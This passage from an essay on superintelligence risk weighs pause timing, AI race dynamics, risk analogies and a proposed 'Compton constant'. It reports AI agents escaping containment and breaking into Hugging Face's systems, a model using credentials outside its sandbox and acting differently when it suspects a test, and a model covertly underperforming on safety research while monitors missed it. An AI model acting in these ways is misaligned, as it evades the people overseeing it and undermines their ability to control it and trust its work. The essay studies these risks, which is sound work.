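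Delay therefore has to produce enough safety research to make up for the extra exposure. Gan works through a scenario based on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation. The scenario covers the 18 months between AI that can fully automate software engineering and AI that surpasses the best human experts at almost everything. In this scenario, developing AI at full speed carries a 75% chance that people permanently lose control. A regulator wants to keep that risk below about 1% a month, but doesn't want to delay any stage by more than a year in case a rival catches up.

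To meet the safety limit, researchers would have to halve the danger of the final system nearly six times. If each halving takes about three months with all of a company's computers used for safety research, this takes at least 17 months. The deadline allows 30 months in total, so it may be possible to meet both the limit and the deadline. But if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both.

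One option is to do only safety research at first and develop the stronger systems afterwards. Computing power in the scenario quadruples every year, so a company that waits a year to develop them can match the original pace with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use many of the others for safety. Even at the lowest productivity for which this plan works, the chance of disaster falls from 75% to 8%.

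The productivity of safety research corresponds to *r* in the timing rule, and Gan points out that nobody has measured it. When the reason to hurry is natural risk, this uncertainty hardly matters, because waiting is better for almost any plausible value of *r*. It matters much more when the reason is another dangerous technology, a rival, or the deaths of people alive now.

### Nobody sets the date alone

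All these calculations describe what a single decision-maker should do. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan notes that extreme uncertainty is a reason to delay under standard investment theory, yet the United States and China are speeding up AI development while acknowledging that it could cause a global catastrophe. Tan explains this as a race to act first.

Suppose two countries each estimate that launching now carries a 20% risk and that waiting ten years would reduce it to 5%. Both would be safer if both waited. But if one expects the other to launch next year with a 30% risk, it may decide that launching first at 20% is safer. The other can reason the same way, so both may hurry even though neither thinks now is the best time to launch.

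Bostrom thinks the most attractive pause is one in which the leading developer uses some of its lead for extra safety work. This needs no new regulator, and it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that present leads are only a few months, far shorter than the optimal waits in many of his models. A longer pause would need governments to agree, and he lists many ways it could go wrong. Development might move to less careful countries or to secret military projects, or the pause might become permanent. Computers could also keep improving during the pause, so that AI would advance suddenly when it ended.

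These are good reasons to design a pause carefully, but some of them weaken if the agreement also covers computing hardware and includes inspections. Even with these objections, natural hazards are not a reason to race. A ten-year pause would add about 1 in 100,000 to humanity's natural risk of extinction. Even if the pause lowered the launch risk only from 10% to 9.9%, that reduction would be a hundred times larger than the added natural risk.

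## Superintelligence as a deliberate project, and the comparisons made about it

Unlike natural hazards, superintelligence gives companies a reason to race, and several are doing so. Russell's answer to the black-hole objection assumes that people are trying to build superintelligence and might succeed. As of December 2026, there is enough evidence to check both assumptions and to see how the builders respond when asked whether their work is safe.

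### What the companies are trying to build

The leaders of several large AI companies describe superintelligence as their goal. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) that the company was "before anything else" a superintelligence research company. A few weeks later Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in *Personal Superintelligence* that it was "now in sight". Another company is called Safe Superintelligence.

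*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes a US congressional commission that in 2024 recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AI as capable as the most competent people. The paper adds that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

Company leaders have reasons to exaggerate, since a grand goal attracts investors and staff. But they are also spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and their own employees take the goal seriously. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", in which staff asked the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. They would probably not have asked for this if they thought the goal was only marketing. They also wrote that the leading companies believe they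 could be close to automating AI research.

### How far they have got

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete in half of its attempts, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Its *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and is now up to 27 hours for public models.

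Growing from 1 hour to 27 over those twenty months took about 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. Progress may have sped up, though METR's newer tasks are harder and the comparison is rough. If the task length keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow tenfold in a year, to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. However, these are largely software tasks, and an AI that fails half the time needs a lot of supervision.

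AI has also solved famous mathematical problems. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, which OpenAI describes in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems, followed in November. It was found with AI, far sooner than the researchers in Grace and colleagues' survey had expected. In papers dated 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*.

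AI has done less well when it has to decide how to approach an open-ended question. In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes a mid-2026 test in which researchers gave an AI agent the central questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' human authors graded the agent's two answers as they would conference submissions, and rejected both. The agent was good at the engineering, but it settled on a narrow approach early and had trouble abandoning it when it wasn't working. Two papers are a small sample, and companies have released stronger models since. But if this weakness persists, it could delay AI's ability to improve itself without human help.

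The record therefore supports Russell's claim that the project might succeed. It also makes Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* look less reassuring. That article argues that AI firms are not very close to building a system that could threaten us, and that policymakers should focus mostly on more urgent risks from AI. Yet it accepts that protective measures will become necessary as AI approaches general intelligence, so faster progress strengthens its own case for working on them now.

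These results raise P(built), the chance that somebody builds a superintelligence, but they don't show that it would be dangerous. A proof in topology is not evidence about whether the system that found it would let people switch it off.

### What the builders answer

The physicists who studied the Large Hadron Collider concluded that any black holes it produced would pose no significant risk. AI developers have been less reassuring. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. That summer, OpenAI's agents had escaped the environment meant to contain them and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response, OpenAI paused some work on its most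 advanced models.

Companies also publish their own assessments. In November 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, as low. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* reports a test in which Anthropic weakened the barriers around the model. The model used files or credentials from outside those barriers in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. However, it also voiced suspicion of a test more often than other recent Claude models did, and a model that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave differently at other times.

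OpenAI reports in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10% of the graded items in a set of coding tasks framed as safety research, and about 16% when similar work was framed as making AI more capable. The model did not disclose that it was doing worse, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the problem. OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts about some of the work but did not find the exact cause. This matters because developers hope to use AI to make later AI safe.

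On 24 November, the Axios article *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. These opinions are anonymous, and outsiders cannot examine the models to check them, but they come from staff with access to the models.

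The White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* adds that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. This is more than Brookhaven had in place when people began to worry about its collider. But the companies will hire their own auditors, much as Brookhaven's director chose his own reviewers, and an auditor can do little about a risk if nobody has specified how much risk is acceptable.

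In 2019, Russell complained that people were giving very little thought to what happens if AI succeeds. That complaint is out of date, because many people are now asking the question, but those building AI do not have a good answer.

An agent that breaks out of a test and hacks a company shows that its developers cannot fully control it, but not that it could kill everyone or would try to. Suppose such escapes are twice as likely if superintelligence would lead to catastrophe as if it would not. Someone who had put the chance of catastrophe at 1% should then raise it to about 2%, and someone who had put it at 50% should raise it to about 67%, so the two would still disagree widely.

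### Pandemics and nuclear war

Because the evidence leaves room for disagreement, people on both sides rely on comparisons with more familiar dangers. The best known is in the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published on 30 May 2023. The signatories, including Russell and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, said that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other large-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

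The only natural hazard in the statement is disease, which people can make worse by travelling or engineering viruses. The statement leaves out asteroids and volcanoes. Pandemics and nuclear war already had treaties, agencies and budgets, so the comparison suggests that AI should have them too. The same two dangers had most worried Americans in YouGov's poll the month before.

The signatories did not claim that AI was as likely as nuclear war to kill everyone, and they gave no probability. Some critics suspected them of seeking publicity, or of hoping for rules that would hold back smaller competitors. The statement is good evidence that many experts took the danger seriously, but it contains no argument that might persuade a doubtful reader.

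Nuclear war is also an imperfect comparison, because states build nuclear weapons to threaten harm, whereas AI companies are trying to build something useful. A commentary from RUSI, a British defence institute, sidesteps this difference by treating superintelligence as a weapon that would control itself. It argues that humanity has only narrowly avoided nuclear disaster even with people in command. This argument is strong for people who already expect a superintelligence to have dangerous aims of its own, but sceptics deny that it would have them.

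### Two kinds of asteroid

Five weeks before the statement, Tegmark (2023), in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, compared AI to an asteroid. He wrote that if astronomers found a large asteroid heading our way, and half of them gave it at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction, we would expect a huge effort to deflect it. A survey had found that half of AI researchers gave AI similar odds, he wrote, yet people responded with denial, mockery and resignation, as they do to the comet in the satirical film *Don't Look Up*.

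Tegmark sorts the excuses under headings such as "There is no asteroid", for people who think superintelligence is impossible, and "We'll be fine even if the asteroid hits us", for people who think it would be harmless. He answers the second group with the example of the West African black rhino. Humans drove it extinct without hating it, because they were cleverer and had other uses for its horns and habitat.

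In a 2023 Noema essay, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely and compare the risk to that of an asteroid impact. They point out that an asteroid could wipe us out, but that we spend little on preventing it because an impact is improbable and other problems are more pressing. They think superintelligence should be treated in much the same way, with some research but without making it a global priority.

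The two essays reach opposite conclusions because their comparisons use different asteroids. Tegmark's is like Russell's imaginary asteroid of 2069, which astronomers have already found on a collision course. Richards and colleagues mean the average danger from undiscovered asteroids. Each comparison assumes a probability that still needs to be proved, so it cannot persuade someone who starts with a different one.

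Tegmark's 10% is also much less solid than an astronomer's would be. Researchers' answers to such questions vary with the wording, and nobody can refine them with a telescope, as astronomers did with the impact odds for asteroid 2024 YR4. On the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Max Tegmark's new Time article*, a reader who praised the essay expected LeCun to find the asteroid comparison hard to answer. That may make the comparison good publicity, but it doesn't make the 10% more accurate.

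Undiscovered asteroids are a worse comparison for a deliberate project, for the reason Russell gave about black holes. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, makes the same point with ice-nine, a form of water in a Kurt Vonnegut novel that freezes any water it touches. Some people argue that ice-nine must be impossible, because otherwise it would have formed by chance and frozen the oceans long ago. Nielsen replies that its absence so far means it is unlikely to form by chance in the next thousand years, but tells us very little about whether someone could design it.

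Besides the asteroid comparison, Richards and colleagues argue that when one species has wiped out another, it has usually done so by competing for resources, hunting it or changing its environment, and that AI cannot do any of these on its own. In their view, AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so it would have good reason to keep us alive. It could do without us only if machines ran everything from mines to chip factories, and people could step in at each stage of building such an economy.

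This is a good reason to think sudden extinction is unlikely, and automating the whole physical economy is still a long way off. It is a weaker reason to think we won't lose control. Axios describes a scenario by Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, in which AI agents earn money and buy their own computing power. Such agents would still need people to run the power stations, but those people wouldn't need to have any control over the agents. The checkpoints also protect us only if somebody notices each one and is willing to stop there, and stopping is harder when a rival is close behind.

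Some writers use asteroids only to show that a danger is possible. Campanella (2024) writes that the arrival of an intelligence that could marginalise humanity is as plausible as a future asteroid strike or human evolution. The comparison doesn't settle whether to worry, since an asteroid strike is certain to happen eventually but very unlikely this century.

### AI as electricity

Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing policy on estimates of extinction risk. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world gradually and under human control. Factory owners took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because they first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

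They distinguish what AI can do in a laboratory from what people let it do, so rapid progress in mathematics and programming does not refute their view. They also think that an AI system would have to prove itself in minor roles before anyone trusted it with important ones, and that misaligned systems would usually fail at that stage. They want governments to prepare society to withstand many kinds of failure instead of trying to stop a superintelligence from appearing.

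Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison of AI to electricity assumes that the two will fail in similar ways. When bad wiring burns down a house, other people can improve their wiring. Learning from failures in this way has worked well for AI so far, since people could still investigate and respond after even the worst escapes. No one could learn from a failure that ended humanity, so the argument depends on smaller failures coming first and people learning from them in time.

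They also rely on AI spreading slowly where it could do the most harm. Hospitals and banks may well take decades to rely on it, but AI companies can use a new model the day they finish training it, and they are trying to automate their own research. The escape into Hugging Face shows that a model can cause trouble outside a company before customers have decided whether to trust it.

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, thinks both sides pay too much attention to AI systems that go out of control. He argues that the main danger is the power superintelligence would give people, because it would make destructive technologies easier to create. On this view, someone who finds a rogue AI implausible still has good reason to worry. But most of this harm would be intended, and asking developers whether their system obeys people would not help much if those people meant to do harm.

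### The Compton constant

If comparisons settle so little, an alternative is to calculate the danger. In 2025 Tegmark proposed that AI companies should estimate a "Compton constant", the probability of losing control of superintelligence. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), a paper he co-wrote on how weaker AI systems might supervise stronger ones, introduced the term. It notes that published opinions about this probability range from negligible (LeCun) to 10% to 20% (Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic) and higher.

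PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* reports that Tegmark put the chance of a highly advanced AI threatening humanity at 90%. He said "it's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'" and wanted several companies to agree on a method for calculating the risk, partly because a shared result would put political pressure on them to act.

The name is misleading, because the physicists at Los Alamos probably never calculated the odds of igniting the atmosphere. Engels and colleagues call the story apocryphal, and they give Compton's limit as 3 in 100,000, ten times the figure in the interview it comes from. The physicists did have a physical argument for safety, and nobody has a comparable argument about superintelligence.

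Engels and colleagues took a small step towards estimating the Compton constant by setting AI models against each other in four games. In one, a model hid harmful code in a program and another tried to find it. From the results, they estimated how often a supervisor would succeed against an opponent 400 points stronger on a scale like the one used to rate chess players. The estimates ranged from 9% to 52%, depending on the game. Engels and colleagues suggest that more realistic tests could provide an estimate of the constant, but a game in which researchers tell a model to cheat cannot show how often a model would try to cheat without being told to.

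They also show how the danger would add up if people had to keep control on many separate occasions. If *p* is the chance of losing control each time, and *τ* is the time between occasions, the chance of still having control after a time *t* is:

**P(t) = (1 − p)^(t/τ)**

The time it takes for this chance to fall to one half is:

**half-life = τ × ln(1/2) ÷ ln(1 − p)**

If companies launched one dangerous system a year and each had a 10% chance of escaping control for good, there would be an even chance of losing control within 6.6 years. At 0.1% per launch, it would take about 690 years. A series of launches therefore turns a transition risk into something like a state risk. These figures assume that the chance per launch stays the same. It would fall if developers learned from each success, and rise if each new system were harder to control than the last.

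Even a rough estimate would be useful if companies had to publish their reasoning, because critics could then look for weak steps, as Kent did with the colliders. But if each company feeds its own guesses into an agreed formula, the result will look more scientific than it is.

### The cliff and the petrol

In a New York Times article, Russell (2019) compares people who think superintelligence will never arrive to a bus driver with all of humanity on board. The driver admits to driving towards a cliff as fast as possible but expects to "run out of gas before we get there". Russell says he would rather not take the risk.

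The comparison to a bus being driven towards a cliff fits AI researchers who work towards general-purpose AI and reassure the public by predicting that they will fail. It is fairer than the asteroid comparison in one respect, because the bus, like AI research, moves only if people keep it moving. But like the Russian roulette comparison, it leaves out the benefits. A safe superintelligence might cure diseases, and the article itself warns that curtailing research would mean giving up enormous benefits.

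How much further AI can improve is partly an empirical question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that when developers use ten times as much computing power to train a model, its performance tends to improve by a predictable amount. This pattern has held while models have grown a millionfold in size, but it is not a law of nature and could break down at larger scales. Better scores also don't guarantee a useful product. OpenAI, for example, discontinued its GPT-4.5 model even though it had improved as expected. The pattern is a reason to doubt that progress will stop soon, but it doesn't prove that progress will continue all the way to superintelligence.

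In Russell's remark, the petrol corresponds to P(built) and the cliff to P(catastrophe if built). The progress of 2025 and 2026 is bad news for anyone who was counting on AI development to stall before it reached superintelligence. It has much less effect on the position of sceptics such as Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect gradual, manageable change. Russell's remark doesn't answer them, because it assumes that building superintelligence would lead to catastrophe.

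### A systematic reading of the arguments

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, an update of a 2025 study, tried to find where such arguments diverge. They used transcripts from April 2018 to March 2026 of the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many AI researchers and executives. Two AI models broke each guest's case into a conclusion and its premises, including unstated ones, and a third model combined their work. Two people checked 200 of these chains of reasoning and had no reservations about 196.

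Koçak and colleagues then paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one from a different speaker. The two conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the 9,182 pairs. For the contradictory pairs, the researchers used the models to look for root disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled all the others. The table compares how often speakers used each kind of premise with how often it was a root of their disagreement.

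| Kind of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about the present | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| What is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |

The remaining few per cent concern definitions. Optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about how AI will develop and what it will cause, and seldom about present facts or whether extinction would be bad. The follow-up to the 2022 tournament reached a similar conclusion after months of discussion among a few experts.

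LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and thinks defences will keep up, with each person's AI assistant blocking manipulative messages much as a spam filter does. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual-motion machine, because such control would require flawless software for ever. A spam filter can miss one message in a thousand and still be good, so which comparison fits depends on whether people could recover from a failure.

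The method has limits. Podcast guests are not a random sample of experts, and Koçak and colleagues did not judge whether any argument was sound. The study also pairs interviews recorded up to eight years apart, so an optimist from 2018 may count as disagreeing with a pessimist from 2026 even if the optimist has since changed their mind. Speakers may also leave out values they take for granted. The researchers used models to try to reconstruct such premises, but the models could have missed some.

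If the finding is right, it is moderately encouraging, since research and experience can settle disagreements about causes more easily than disagreements about values. It would also explain why comparisons are so popular and so rarely change anyone's mind. Each comparison includes a claim about causes, such as that an asteroid destroys what it hits, that electricity spreads slowly, or that a bus that goes over a cliff does not come back. That claim is the disputed part of the argument, so anyone who accepts the comparison has already accepted it.

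### A danger that people can choose to stop

The asteroid comparison conveys scale and urgency well. Everybody understands that an asteroid could kill people in every country, that it could do so without malice, and that we would have to prepare before it arrived. Tegmark wanted readers to understand the same things about superintelligence.

An asteroid keeps coming unless somebody pushes it away, whereas superintelligence will arrive only if people keep working on it. Tegmark has trouble fitting this difference into his asteroid comparison. Two of his headings, "Don't deflect the asteroid, because it's valuable" and "Let's make the asteroid hit the U.S. first", make sense only for something that people want and compete to obtain. By the end of the essay he has switched to the image of a cliff, and writes that there is "still time for us to slow down".

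Treating AI as an approaching object can make people fatalistic. Nielsen became frustrated with the phrase "probability of doom" because he often heard people at AI companies use it as though their own decisions had no effect on that probability. He also notes that a convincing argument that something is dangerous tends to reduce the danger. If someone had shown in the early 1940s that an atomic bomb would set fire to the atmosphere, governments would have been much less likely to build one. An equally convincing argument about an asteroid would not change its course, though it might persuade us to launch a rocket.

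Comparing AI to asteroids can also mislead sceptics. We can safely ignore most asteroids because astronomers have found nearly all the large ones and know where they are going. Someone who gives AI the same low priority is relying on the future decisions of a few companies and governments, which nobody can predict as reliably as an orbit.

Stopping is also harder than the cliff comparison suggests, because several companies are driving. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that many industry leaders now think they may soon need to slow down, but that no company can risk doing so alone. In a September 2026 letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the companies to agree on a common pace until safety research had overtaken the race for more capable systems. *On restraining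 AI development for the sake of safety*, by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, gives the basic reason for slowing down, which is that safety work takes time at every stage, and a developer who moves on too soon may build a system that nobody can control.

Deflecting an asteroid would cost some money and deprive nobody of anything, but halting AI would delay whatever good it might do. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" said the world did not yet have methods for slowing the most advanced AI work everywhere at once. They asked for an international effort to develop such methods, not for a halt.
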